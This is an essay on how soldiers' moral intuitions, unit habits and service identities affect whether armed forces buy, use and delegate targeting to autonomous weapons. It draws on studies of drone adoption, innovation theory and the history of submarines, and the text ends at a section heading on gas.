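# How military operator culture affects the adoption of autonomous weapons

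## What are autonomous weapons, and what is operator culture?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Navies and air defence units have had a few such weapons for decades. Many armed forces now want more of them, partly because of the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links that most drones depend on. A drone that finds its own target needs no link, and it can act faster than a distant pilot. Renic and Christensen (2024), in *Drones, the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the Future of Armed Conflict*, give both as reasons why militaries favour autonomy, but they also identify serious technical, moral and legal problems with it.

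Cost, technical limits, law and the pressure of war all affect whether an armed force adopts a working weapon. Operator culture may also affect this decision. It consists of the shared moral intuitions, unit habits and professional identity that shape how operators judge a weapon. An "operator" is anyone in uniform who uses, supervises or commands a weapon in action, from a drone pilot to the commander of a missile battery.

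### After activation

A weapon is autonomous if it selects its own target after launch, even if a person chose the area it searches and decided to launch it. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, is an old and simple example. Its crew sends it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it attacks a radar whose signal it detects. The crew need not know in advance which radar it will attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the American definition, which does not require artificial intelligence.

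Most writers borrow the American definition. The Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the 2012 and 2023 versions and found almost no change. The Pentagon deleted the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person.

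States have also worked on a common description in a United Nations expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person has set the parameters of the target. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group adopted its final report, including a characterization of these weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The description is not part of a treaty. States failed to agree on a treaty mandate in November, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

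Much of the difficulty lies in the word "select". Suppose a brigade spots a formation of enemy tanks and sends a swarm of drones to destroy it. People chose the target, so under the American directive the swarm is only semi-autonomous. But an article in Just Security describes a case where the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and the drones start to hunt for single tanks in the area. The directive does not settle whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous then. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN group offered a test shortly before the group adopted its report. People select the target if those who plan or carry out the attack have picked out a particular formation, but the system does if they give it a class of objects and it determines which ones to attack. By that test, a swarm that falls back on attacking any tank in the area is selecting its own targets.

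The chair also explained that the UN characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Just Security puts more weight on permission, and argues that a weapon becomes autonomous partly through "the choice to let it do so". The disagreement matters for any study of operators because a drone can have a capability for years before anyone allows its use. It is clearer to define autonomous weapons by their capability and treat whether their owners let them use it as a separate question.

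### What autonomous weapons are not

An uncrewed system is any aircraft, vehicle or vessel with nobody aboard, and most uncrewed systems in service are not autonomous weapons. The American Predator, for example, was remotely piloted. A pilot and a sensor operator at a ground station, often on another continent, watched the video, chose the target and fired the missile.

Terminal guidance comes closer. It steers a drone to a target that its pilot has already chosen, even if the radio link fails on the way. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small flying bomb that can circle before it strikes), worked this way. According to Just Security, operators flew it by hand for most of the mission and gave up control only for the last dive. The boundary is less clear when the software can do more than follow a chosen target. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian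 raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones had computer vision that could identify and rank targets on its own.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. It does not carry out attacks itself. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses, combines satellite images, drone video and other feeds and marks possible targets on a map for staff to examine. Such software can still influence who is killed, and a person who approves forty recommendations in an hour may contribute little judgement to any of them. Legally and mechanically, though, the attack does not go ahead until that person approves it.

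This is why *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum and finds no universally accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon. A working definition doesn't require such a test. It only has to distinguish cases where a person picks the target from cases where the machine does.

### Who can approve or stop an attack

Military writers usually describe human involvement by the person's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after launch.

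The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles at close range, is an example of a supervised autonomous weapon. Its computer detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, according to RAND's *Considering Military Culture and Values When Adopting AI* (2020). The crew can switch it off, but they have little time to decide when a missile is seconds away. The most likely recent example of a weapon with nobody in the loop is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous.

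The American definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Public debate often misses this and tends to assume that American policy requires a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials keep citing this requirement even though it does not exist.

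### Operator culture

Culture is a loose word, and it can explain anything if nobody pins it down. It helps to look for it at three levels.

The smallest element of operator culture is one person's moral intuition, the sense, before any argument, that a way of killing is fair or shameful. People have reacted this way to new weapons before. In her RAND commentary, Marta Kepe quotes a complaint that the first users of gunpowder were "cowards and shirkers" who dared not face the men they shot. Unit habit is what a crew or platoon does without being told. It includes who double-checks a target, which alarms people ignore, and how long they wait before they fire. Service identity is broader. It is what members of an air force, a navy or an infantry regiment believe defines them, and promotions and medals reinforce it. Combat veterans were outraged when the Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare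 Medal for drone pilots, a dispute about status rather than how well the aircraft worked. Kepe recounts that the department withdrew the medal and instead added an "R", for remote, to some existing non-combat awards.

Doctrine, unlike culture, is an armed force's official teaching on how to fight, including who may decide what. A general can change doctrine with a signature, but habits and loyalties change more slowly, and sometimes in a different direction. Most Western forces, for instance, officially teach mission command, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation and trusts subordinates to choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found "considerable differences in its implementation" among the forces that profess it. Culture, training and equipment could each help explain why forces with similar doctrine act differently.

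Not every refusal is cultural. A gunner who distrusts a sensor because it failed in last week's trial is reasoning from evidence. Culture is a more likely explanation when people with the same weapon, task and information make different decisions, and those decisions vary with the group they belong to.

An invented example shows the levels together. An infantry platoon holds a road outside a village, and the army issues it drones that can search an area marked on a map, recognise armoured vehicles and dive on one without human approval. A switch on the control tablet selects a more cautious mode, in which the drone sends a picture and waits for a tap on the screen. Doctrine lets the company commander permit the self-directed mode where there are no civilians, and he does so.

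Corporal Varga, who flies the drones, leaves the switch on the cautious setting. She has no complaint about the camera, but she feels that somebody should look at a vehicle before its crew burns inside it. Not everyone in the platoon shares this moral intuition, but they do share a habit. Since they nearly hit a neighbouring unit's truck, nobody fires until a second soldier has said "confirmed" over the radio. No manual contains this rule, and newcomers learn it within a day. The regiment has always admired marksmen, so its drone pilots win respect for hits they fly by hand but not for hits on targets the drone found itself.

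Three weeks later the enemy starts jamming. The pictures stop arriving and drones drop into the fields. Varga's opinion has not changed, but the platoon commander reaches over and moves the switch.

If the crate had gone to a mortar section, whose crews routinely fire at places they cannot see, the crew might have moved the switch on the first morning. Culture can speed up a weapon's adoption as well as delay it. In the platoon, wartime need ended the delay, so an observer who arrived in the fourth week would have seen a unit at ease with autonomy and misunderstood why.

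### Three steps of adoption

"Adoption" covers three steps: a force buys a system in quantity, its units use it, and then somebody allows it to attack without anyone approving each target. The third step is delegation, because the decision to attack passes from a person to the machine. Varga's army had completed the first two steps well before it delegated anything.

Different people control each step, so a force can complete one without moving on to the next. Ministries and procurement offices buy the equipment. Units may leave it in its boxes if they lack training or spare batteries, or if the sergeant doesn't think it is worth carrying. Delegation depends on commanders, lawyers and the rules for opening fire, and in practice also on the operator holding the tablet.

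The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril could operate as autonomous weapons, but their users run them as semi-autonomous ones. The drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, coordinate with one another and, according to Just Security, carry out a whole mission. Anduril markets them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage.

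Just Security notes that these policies often follow from technical weaknesses, such as software that meets conditions nobody foresaw, is hacked by an enemy or attacks the wrong target. The policies are therefore not quite proof of cultural restraint. A cautious setting may reflect soldiers' values, a lawyer's advice or an honest reading of test results, and outsiders cannot tell which from the setting alone.

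Soldiers can also delegate more to a weapon than its manufacturer says it intends. The Turkish firm STM says a human operator fully performs the strike missions of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 UN report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets. If they are right, the third step happened in the field without an announcement, but STM disputes their conclusion.

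### Control and trust

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard that people should keep enough understanding, time and authority over each use of force to be responsible for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), treats realistic testing and predictable, reliable targeting functions as essential to such control. States still disagree about what the standard requires, and the UN expert group now prefers to speak of human judgement and control suited to the context.

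Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when one should have doubted it. Varga would show it if her drone sent a blurred picture of a tractor labelled "armoured vehicle" and she tapped the screen to approve it because the label had been right all week. Having a human in the loop offers little protection against this bias, since the human is the one who approves the error.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting a machine's output when one should have accepted it. For example, a pilot might see the software fail once and from then on trust only her own eye, even though it misses more often than the software does. In its December 2025 draft, the UN group asks states to limit automation bias but includes no matching clause on algorithm aversion.

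Both terms depend on how much a person should trust the machine, so applying them requires knowing how often the machine and the person are each right under the conditions at hand. Low trust in a machine that is often wrong is not aversion. Varga's objection fits neither term, because she might accept that the drone identifies vehicles better than she does and still want a person to look first.

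## How could soldiers' culture speed up or hold back a weapon?

Corporal Varga could leave her drones on the cautious setting, but she had no say in whether her army bought them. Generals and officials had already decided that, and they had their own loyalties. An attitude that speeds up one step of adoption may therefore have no effect on the next step, or may slow it down.

### From attitudes to adoption

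Professional identity is the most familiar way that soldiers' culture affects adoption. People who have spent years mastering a skill tend to resist a machine that makes it worthless. American naval aviators receive a grade for every landing on an aircraft carrier, and good grades bring status. In *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, a doctoral study by an Air Force officer, Grant (2020) argues that a drone that lands itself would take away both. Identity affects purchases most, because senior officers decide what their service asks for. It usually slows purchases, but it can speed up the purchase of a machine that resembles what the service already admires. At a Hoover Institution talk in 2025, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who once served as an intelligence officer in a fighter squadron, gave the example of the Air Force's work on AI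 that can dogfight, though her squadron had rarely expected to dogfight. Identity is more likely to hold back delegation, since people who see the decision to fire as the core of their job will probably give it up last.

Promotion affects a weapon's adoption slowly. If drone crews seldom rise, ambitious officers avoid the job, which leaves units short of good people. Twenty years later, few generals will argue for the weapon when the service divides its budget. The US Air Force created a separate career field for drone pilots in October 2010. Spinetta (2013) recounts that by June 2011 Defense Secretary Robert Gates was citing their low promotion rates and telling the service to do better. A good career path speeds up both purchase and use. It could also slow the handover of decisions to the machine, because a community of drone pilots with its own squadrons and commanders has a reason to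 want a pilot for every drone.

The wish to protect one's own troops speeds up the first two steps. General Henry Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wrote in 1944 that by sending machines "you are saving lives at the outset" (quoted in Ehrhard (2010), *Air Force UAVs*). This wish gives less reason to delegate, because a crew on another continent is no safer if the aircraft chooses its own targets. Protecting troops becomes a stronger reason to delegate when jamming cuts the link and soldiers would otherwise have to go forward in the drone's place. Troops close to the target may want more human control. US Marines told Schneider and her co-author Julia Macdonald that they distrusted remotely piloted aircraft in "danger close" strikes, which land near enough to hit friendly forces.

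Rivalry can lead a service to buy a weapon it does not much like so that no other service gets it. Ehrhard found that competition within the Air Force between the command that ran the nuclear bombers and the one that ran the fighters produced a burst of drone prototypes. But rivalry can also make a service refuse a system it would have to share. Grant suspects that the Navy's dislike of joint programmes contributed to its slow uptake of the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, though he admits he cannot show a correlation. There is little reason to expect rivalry to affect how much a service delegates to the weapon, since a service can win a mission and still have its own people approve every shot.

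Some soldiers believe that a technology is coming whatever they think of it. In the first episode of their podcast, *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald describe Marines who had just listed their doubts about uncrewed aircraft when one of them raised a hand and said that they might not like it, "but unmanned is inevitable". This belief speeds up purchases because it makes objection seem pointless, and the purchases then appear to confirm it. But it doesn't make troops trust the drones, so a force can end up with a large stock that its troops would rather not rely on. The history of drones supports the belief only weakly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Ehrhard, who studied four decades of American drones, called interest in them "a cyclical phenomenon" and "not progressive", although he was speaking long before the war in Ukraine.

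Trust learned from use affects the second and third steps, and it can speed up or hold back a weapon. The Pioneer, a small surveillance drone that the US Navy flew from its ships, initially had 363 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, when the accepted rate for traditional aircraft was 15 to 25. Grant writes that its reputation among operators suffered. Such distrust becomes cultural only when newcomers still learn it after engineers have fixed the machine's faults.

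Trust in an armed drone seems harder to earn. A Navy captain told Grant that his service would accept one only if the technology was foolproof and a person stayed in the loop. Grant points out that crews already fire many weapons they cannot call back, and he thinks they are comfortable with those weapons because a person has deliberately identified each target. If he is right, the officers object to letting the machine select targets, and a better safety record would only partly answer that objection.

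### What theories of military innovation predict

Scholars have argued for forty years about what makes armed forces change. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) builds on an earlier survey by Adam Grissom and sorts their answers into four schools, which stress civilian leaders, rivalry between services, competition within a service, and culture.

Barry Posen, whose 1984 book on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars founded the field, argued that armed forces seldom remake themselves until civilian leaders intervene, usually helped by a maverick officer who knows the organization. If his theory holds for autonomous weapons, purchases and permissions will change soon after a minister demands it, most likely when the country feels threatened. Operators' attitudes would then slow adoption, but a determined politician could overcome them.

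Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that military change succeeds when senior officers adopt a "new theory of victory" and open a path to promotion for younger officers who practise it. This takes about as long as it takes a lieutenant to become a general. On Rosen's theory, a minister who dismisses an obstructive chief of staff will achieve little if the promotion boards keep choosing the same kind of officer. The theory also implies that the best early sign of adoption would be whether the first people to command autonomous units are promoted, and that procurement budgets would be a poor guide.

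The cultural school starts from how officers interpret their situation. Elizabeth Kier studied the French army after politicians shortened conscription. Its officers were convinced that short-service soldiers could only defend, so they built a defensive doctrine, although the law did not require one. Dima Adamsky compared how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel dealt with precision weapons and new sensors. Soviet theorists described how these technologies would change war before their country could build many of them, while the Americans had them first and worked out their significance later. Both studies imply that armed forces will use the same autonomous weapon differently, according to their older habits.

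All four schools look mainly at the top of the organisation. After the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, researchers paid more attention to changes that soldiers make for themselves. Griffin describes Nina Kollars's research on gun trucks, which troops improvised to protect convoys. The troops' informal networks solved the immediate problem without necessarily changing the army permanently. Sergio Catignani found that clever adaptation in the field can even reduce the pressure on an army to learn as an institution. In the same way, a platoon could start letting its drones choose targets while official doctrine stayed unchanged.

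Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that whether an innovation spreads between states depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation must change to use it. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganisation, so money was the main barrier. Carrier warfare required both heavy spending and major reorganisation, and most navies turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Suicide bombing was cheap but hard for an established group to adopt. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz uses this difficulty to explain why al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded by other methods, did not.

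A cheap drone that finds its own targets looks more like the last case than like an aircraft carrier. Many states can afford one, so how well a state uses it should depend on how well it can reorganise its forces, and long success with crewed weapons may make that harder. But the theory treats the difficulty of reorganising as a single quantity, although it can come from rigid command structures, a shortage of technicians or wounded pride, and only wounded pride is clearly cultural.

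### *The Hand Behind Unmanned*

Schneider and Macdonald apply several of these ideas to American weapons in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). They ask why the United States bought some kinds of unmanned systems and neglected others, using "unmanned" broadly to include mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as well as drones. According to New Books Network, they draw on military doctrine and writings, historical material, and interviews with senior decision-makers. Carl Rhodes, who reviewed the book for the Australian Army's research centre, says the interviewees included former defence secretary William Perry and former deputy secretary Robert Work. Schneider and Macdonald use process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see which causes were at work at each point.

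They conclude that service identity mattered most. Each service favoured technology that fitted its view of itself and of the next war. Where that view gave little guidance, the services relied on two beliefs.

Believers in military revolutions held that technology changes war in sudden leaps and that the first country to exploit a leap wins. The main source of this belief was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon think tank that closed in March 2025. In the 1980s his office translated Soviet research on automation. Marshall had no weapons budget, so he spread his ideas by teaching and encouraging junior officers and academics, many of whom later held senior posts. Robert Work, who took part in Marshall's war games, became deputy defence secretary and promoted the "third offset", a plan to stay ahead of rivals through AI and autonomy. These men wanted weapons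 that would strike first, at long range and with considerable autonomy.

The other belief was that Americans would stop supporting a war if too many of their soldiers died. Officers who had served in Vietnam, including Colin Powell, still held it in the 1990s, and it led them to favour any weapon that kept Americans out of the enemy's reach. Macdonald said at the launch that beliefs formed in combat proved much "stickier" than Marshall's, which people had to learn in a classroom. The casualty belief was partly wrong. Schneider learned it as a new Air Force officer in 2005, then discovered in graduate school that later research had found Americans tolerate losses better when they believe in a war and expect to win it. The belief kept its influence on purchases because those depended on what officers thought the public would bear.

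After the attacks of September 2001, the casualty belief became dominant. The United States bought Predators and Reapers, which could watch a village for hours at no risk to a pilot, while its stocks of missiles and mines stagnated. In *War Against Terror, the Predator Age*, another episode of their podcast, Schneider and Macdonald describe these aircraft as expensive, easy to shoot down and "not autonomous". The belief therefore did little to advance delegation to machines, although it greatly sped up the purchase and use of drones.

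Beliefs need advocates, and the book gives a large role to those it calls champions. Bernard Schriever pushed ballistic missiles through an Air Force devoted to bombers, and Hyman Rickover had comparable influence in the Navy. Underwater drones need real autonomy because radio can hardly reach them, and Schneider thinks they have stalled partly because the submarine force has no new Rickover. The influence of champions is hard to test, because historians remember those whose weapons succeeded, and equally forceful officers may have backed weapons that are now forgotten.

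The Air Force is the hardest case for a theory of identity, because it is the pilots' service but led the purchase of pilotless aircraft. Schneider and Macdonald point out that fighter pilots did much of the buying. General John Jumper was closely involved when an American fighter went down over Bosnia in 1995, and the difficult rescue led him to consider aircraft that put no pilot at risk. The Air Force also felt insecure about its independence and took on missions that other services might have claimed. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told Schneider and Macdonald that the service would go along with drones as long as they did not "come at the expense of" crewed fighters.

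Much of this is convincing, but culture isn't the only cause. A service that takes over missions to protect its budget is acting out of ordinary bureaucratic interest. Pressure from above also mattered. Gates wanted more drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2008 he dismissed the Air Force chief of staff, Michael Moseley, and chose Norton Schwartz, who believed in drones. Schneider and Macdonald connect the dismissal to the dispute over drones, although Gates publicly attributed it to the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons. Either way, Posen's theory would lead us to expect a civilian to overrule a reluctant service. Identity better explains why the service accepted drones that had a pilot at the controls and didn't threaten to displace fighters.

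Reviewers have argued that outside causes deserve more weight. Wes Hutto, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds the emphasis on champions "somewhat unconvincing", because they got their way only when a war suited the technology they were promoting. Rhodes wanted more on practical usefulness. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could keep watch for longer than crewed aircraft could sustain. Schneider concedes much of this. She calls war "the final arbiter" of innovation and thinks that General Atomics, which built the Predator largely with its own money, would probably have failed without the 2001 attacks. Marshall's story also supports the reviewers. His followers held high office in 2001, yet the wars still led to a different arsenal from the one he had planned. Champions seem to have affected which weapons were ready when a war came, and the war determined which of those programmes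 grew.

Robert Coventry, writing in Studies in Intelligence (2026), objects that the book hardly discusses the CIA's pioneering work on the Predator. The CIA worked with the same aircraft as the Air Force but had no tradition of fighter pilots, so it would have been a useful comparison.

### Culture against its rivals

Coventry quotes the book's claim that service identities are "far more powerful than any capacity-based reasoning", meaning explanations based on money and industrial strength. Grant came close to the opposite conclusion. He used documents and interviews to study ten Air Force and Navy drone programmes between 1991 and 2015, and classed each outcome as rejection, weak adoption or strong adoption. Adoption was weak if the service used the drone but kept its core missions and identity unchanged. In every case of adoption he found mature technology, steady funding and a gap in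 capability. Institutional factors, such as support from Congress and priorities within the service, had the strongest influence, and a severe threat was most likely to override them. Culture mostly affected how strong an adoption was.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different outcomes. Grant asked whether particular programmes survived, while Schneider and Macdonald asked what kind of arsenal emerged over decades. A service's identity can determine which programmes it proposes, and a study that starts with existing programmes will miss that effect. But Grant tested the rival explanations against one another case by case, so his ranking of them is the more reliable guide to why a service bought a given drone. Both studies cover only American forces and contain little about delegation.

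A single case rarely shows whether culture sped up or held back a weapon, because several causes usually act at once. The US Army's Future Combat Systems, a plan from the early 2000s to link crewed vehicles, robots and sensors in one network, is typical, since any one of several problems might have been enough to make it fail. Schneider and Macdonald blame its failure partly on an Army culture that cared more about the crewed vehicles than about the network. They also report that roadside bombs in Iraq undermined the concept of lightly armoured vehicles. The innovation scholar Benjamin Jensen told them that the Army lacked the bandwidth and that the wars had used up the money.

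Cost is the easiest alternative to culture to check as an explanation. If a service turns down a drone that is cheaper and just as good, or refuses one that somebody else will pay for, money is not the reason. A service may also want a weapon but lack the money for it. Horowitz, who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, said at the book launch that the Marine Corps was consistently ready to try cheap uncrewed systems but ran into budget limits. Judged by its purchases alone, it would have looked reluctant.

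If officers resist a weapon because its technology is immature, their resistance should fade once engineers fix the problem. For decades, American drones had no cheap and reliable way to determine their exact position, which Ehrhard calls "a powerful brake" on their adoption. They also had to compete with satellites, which kept improving. If officers still refuse a weapon after such a problem is solved, culture becomes a better explanation.

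Two services that face the same enemy should react to it at about the same time, so enemy action cannot explain why only one of them adopts a weapon when both have the same tasks and equipment. Procurement rules are harder to separate from culture, because the people who write the requirements have a culture of their own. Michael Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, blamed a "traditional military mindset" for extra features that raised the price of a small Army drone from a target of $1,000 to $17,000.

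Secrecy can also make a service seem prejudiced against a weapon it is helping to develop. Gates complained in 2008 that the Air Force had refused in 1992 to help the CIA pay for a pilotless aircraft. Ehrhard's history shows that at about that time the Air Force and its intelligence partners were winding down a huge secret programme for a stealthy drone. Intelligence agencies paid for more than 40 per cent of American drone development between 1960 and 2000, and the Air Force helped to develop every major system they funded. Because this work was secret, outsiders thought the Air Force was indifferent.

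To test culture against any rival explanation, researchers have to measure it before the decision it is supposed to explain. If the only evidence that a unit distrusts autonomy is that it left autonomy switched off, the explanation is circular. Training manuals, promotion records and interviews from earlier years can supply independent evidence. Jeffrey Legro used peacetime military culture in this way to explain restraint in the Second World War. To test how culture affects delegation to a drone, researchers could interview an infantry platoon and a mortar section before either receives it, then record when each crew switches autonomy on or off.

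## Have soldiers' moral objections ever kept a weapon out of use?

Corporal Varga kept her drones on the cautious setting because she felt that somebody should look at a vehicle before a drone killed its crew. Real soldiers have published similar reasons for leaving the decision to a person, and others have defended autonomous weapons on moral grounds. Moral objections have not kept such weapons out of war so far. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that found its own targets near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. There is a longer record for submarines, poison gas and land mines. Officers called each of them dishonourable, and armed forces then had to choose whether to use it.

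### A person who answers for the shot

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues from a friendly-fire mistake that a person must keep the decision to kill. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been in a firefight for twenty hours in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the shots went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

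The mistake could equally support the opposite conclusion, as Ramos partly admits. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and he would welcome it in an advisory role. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little for them to misidentify. He objects to their use in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers judge which it is from behaviour and context, while a computer only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

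That is partly a forecast about technology, and it will weaken if machines become better than tired soldiers at interpreting such scenes. Ramos's own story is poor evidence for human judgement, since he was wrong despite having excellent troops, air support and several sources that agreed. It is more useful as evidence about responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and somebody has to be able to do that however rarely the weapon errs.

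The Australian Army has published a professional version of the same argument. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* holds that only people can bear command responsibility and that machines lack mercy and restraint. It treats guns that shoot down missiles separately from weapons that attack people. It also warns that an officer who approves a strike without understanding the reasons for it may take the blame for something he did not control. Australian artillery practice offers a partial remedy. A computer calculates the firing data, but someone checks the result by hand against maps and safety limits before the crew fires.

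A person can be responsible for an attack without approving every shot. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define good human judgement across the whole engagement rather than concentrate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. On this view, a commander who chooses the place, the time and the kind of target has already exercised judgement. This works well for a column of tanks in a desert but badly in Ramos's street, because no commander can know in advance where a child will be crouching.

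Soldiers sometimes spare enemies they could lawfully kill. Robert Graves, who fought in the First World War, decided not to shoot a bathing German, a story the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, discusses the story and a reply from Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College, who thinks such reluctance rests on a "category mistake", because the two sides in a war are not owed an equal chance. Olsthoorn adds that such mercy could prolong a war and increase the total harm. So even people who teach military ethics disagree about whether a machine that never spared an enemy in this way would be worse.

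The objection that autonomous weapons remove courage from war carries less weight with soldiers than outsiders expect. According to Olsthoorn, the dominant view within the military is that killing without risk is nothing new, since artillery crews and high-flying bombers have long done it. Admiral Gary Roughead, who led the US Navy, said that he never wanted to see his sailors or marines "in a fair fight". Most of those who think a soldier ought to share the danger are civilians. This is Olsthoorn's reading of military opinion, not a survey result, but it fits with Ramos's argument, in which he never complains that a machine would fight without courage.

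Walzer gives shared risk a more practical purpose. He wants soldiers to accept some danger to spare civilians, because their willingness to do so shows that they are serious about protecting them. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO lost nobody while about 500 civilians died. The ethicist Martin Cook observed that NATO aircraft would have bombed more precisely from lower altitudes, where they were easier to hit. Olsthoorn, who thinks restraint defines a soldier better than risk does, answers that a drone can fly low and slowly with nobody aboard. Sending a crewed aircraft instead might endanger both the crew and the people below just to prove the crew's courage.

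### The duty to spare one's own troops

The main moral argument on the other side is that commanders owe their troops protection. Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who spent eight years on active duty in the US Air Force according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, turned this into a "principle of unnecessary risk". A commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to lethal risk if a safer method would achieve the goal equally well, is just, and does not make the world worse. Strawser concluded in 2010 that armed forces have a duty to use drones wherever drones meet these conditions. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones extend "a long historical trajectory" of moving the warrior further from the enemy.

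Strawser limited his argument to aircraft with a person in the loop, as the blog The Other Side of History notes. The argument does not extend directly to autonomous weapons, because distant crews are already safe. But *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale*, an article on the war in Ukraine and earlier wars, points out that the pilots of small drones often work within range of enemy weapons. Strawser's principle favours a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself if it lets these pilots launch it and take cover, and if it attacks as justly as they would. Ramos could accept that principle, but he denies that the drone would attack as justly in close combat.

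Haiden and Richter (2025), in *Autonomous weapons*, argue against a ban on the basis of soldiers' rights and interests. Autonomous weapons could keep people out of dangerous places and relieve drone crews of work that leaves some of them with lifelong trauma. Haiden and Richter stress that many soldiers are conscripts who serve against their will. They concede that the weapons may be dangerous but argue that the usual criticisms apply equally to human soldiers and the weapons they steer. They conclude that the case against a ban is strong and that researchers should work on reducing the weapons' faults.

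The point about conscripts is a good one. The Australian article bases its professional ethic on "unlimited liability", meaning that soldiers are willing to risk death and society gives their profession trust and autonomy in return. A nineteen-year-old whom the state has drafted never made that bargain. The claim that the criticisms apply equally to soldiers is harder to accept. Soldiers misidentify people too, but a court can try a soldier, and when a machine makes the error, there may be nobody who knowingly made the choice. It is also uncertain how much machines would ease a soldier's conscience. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that people who fight in teams with machines can become involved in killing in new ways.

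Senior officers also defend these weapons. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, contends in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that experienced operators who know the laws of war could use them to serve the aims of those who want a ban. Ramos comes from the infantry, but two writers cannot show how their services think. They also disagree less than it seems, since Ramos makes an exception for weapons used in the open sky.

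### Contempt for the submarine

British naval officers' contempt for submarines did not much delay the Royal Navy in buying them. Admiral Arthur Wilson reportedly called submarines underhand and "un-English" in about 1901, and officers of his generation disliked a vessel that hid and then struck without warning. The Royal Navy launched its first submarine in 1901, and by 1914 it had more of them than any other navy.

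The objection to submarines lasted, though, and it affected the role the Royal Navy gave them. Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) describes a navy between the wars that regarded the battleship as the decisive weapon and the submarine as a tool of weaker powers. Submarines also forced warships to escort merchant convoys, a duty the warships' captains found dull. The Royal Navy didn't train submariners or design submarines to attack merchant shipping. It wanted its submarines to gather intelligence and occasionally sink a warship.

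The great powers wrote the moral objection to submarine warfare into law. In 1930 they accepted rules, reaffirmed in 1936, that forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people aboard. By October 1939 Germany was largely ignoring these rules in its war with Britain, and Britain dropped them against Germany in the spring of 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, although its navy, like Britain's, had neglected the submarine between the wars.

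Navies did not stop using submarines against merchant ships, and self-interest explains much of the British objection to the practice. Britain depended on sea trade, so it had good reason to call such attacks barbaric. Legro doubts that self-interest fully explains the objection. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected its main enemy to be Japan, another island dependent on shipping. Britain could not afford the battleships for such a war, yet the Navy never seriously considered a blockade by cheaper submarines.

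### Distaste for gas

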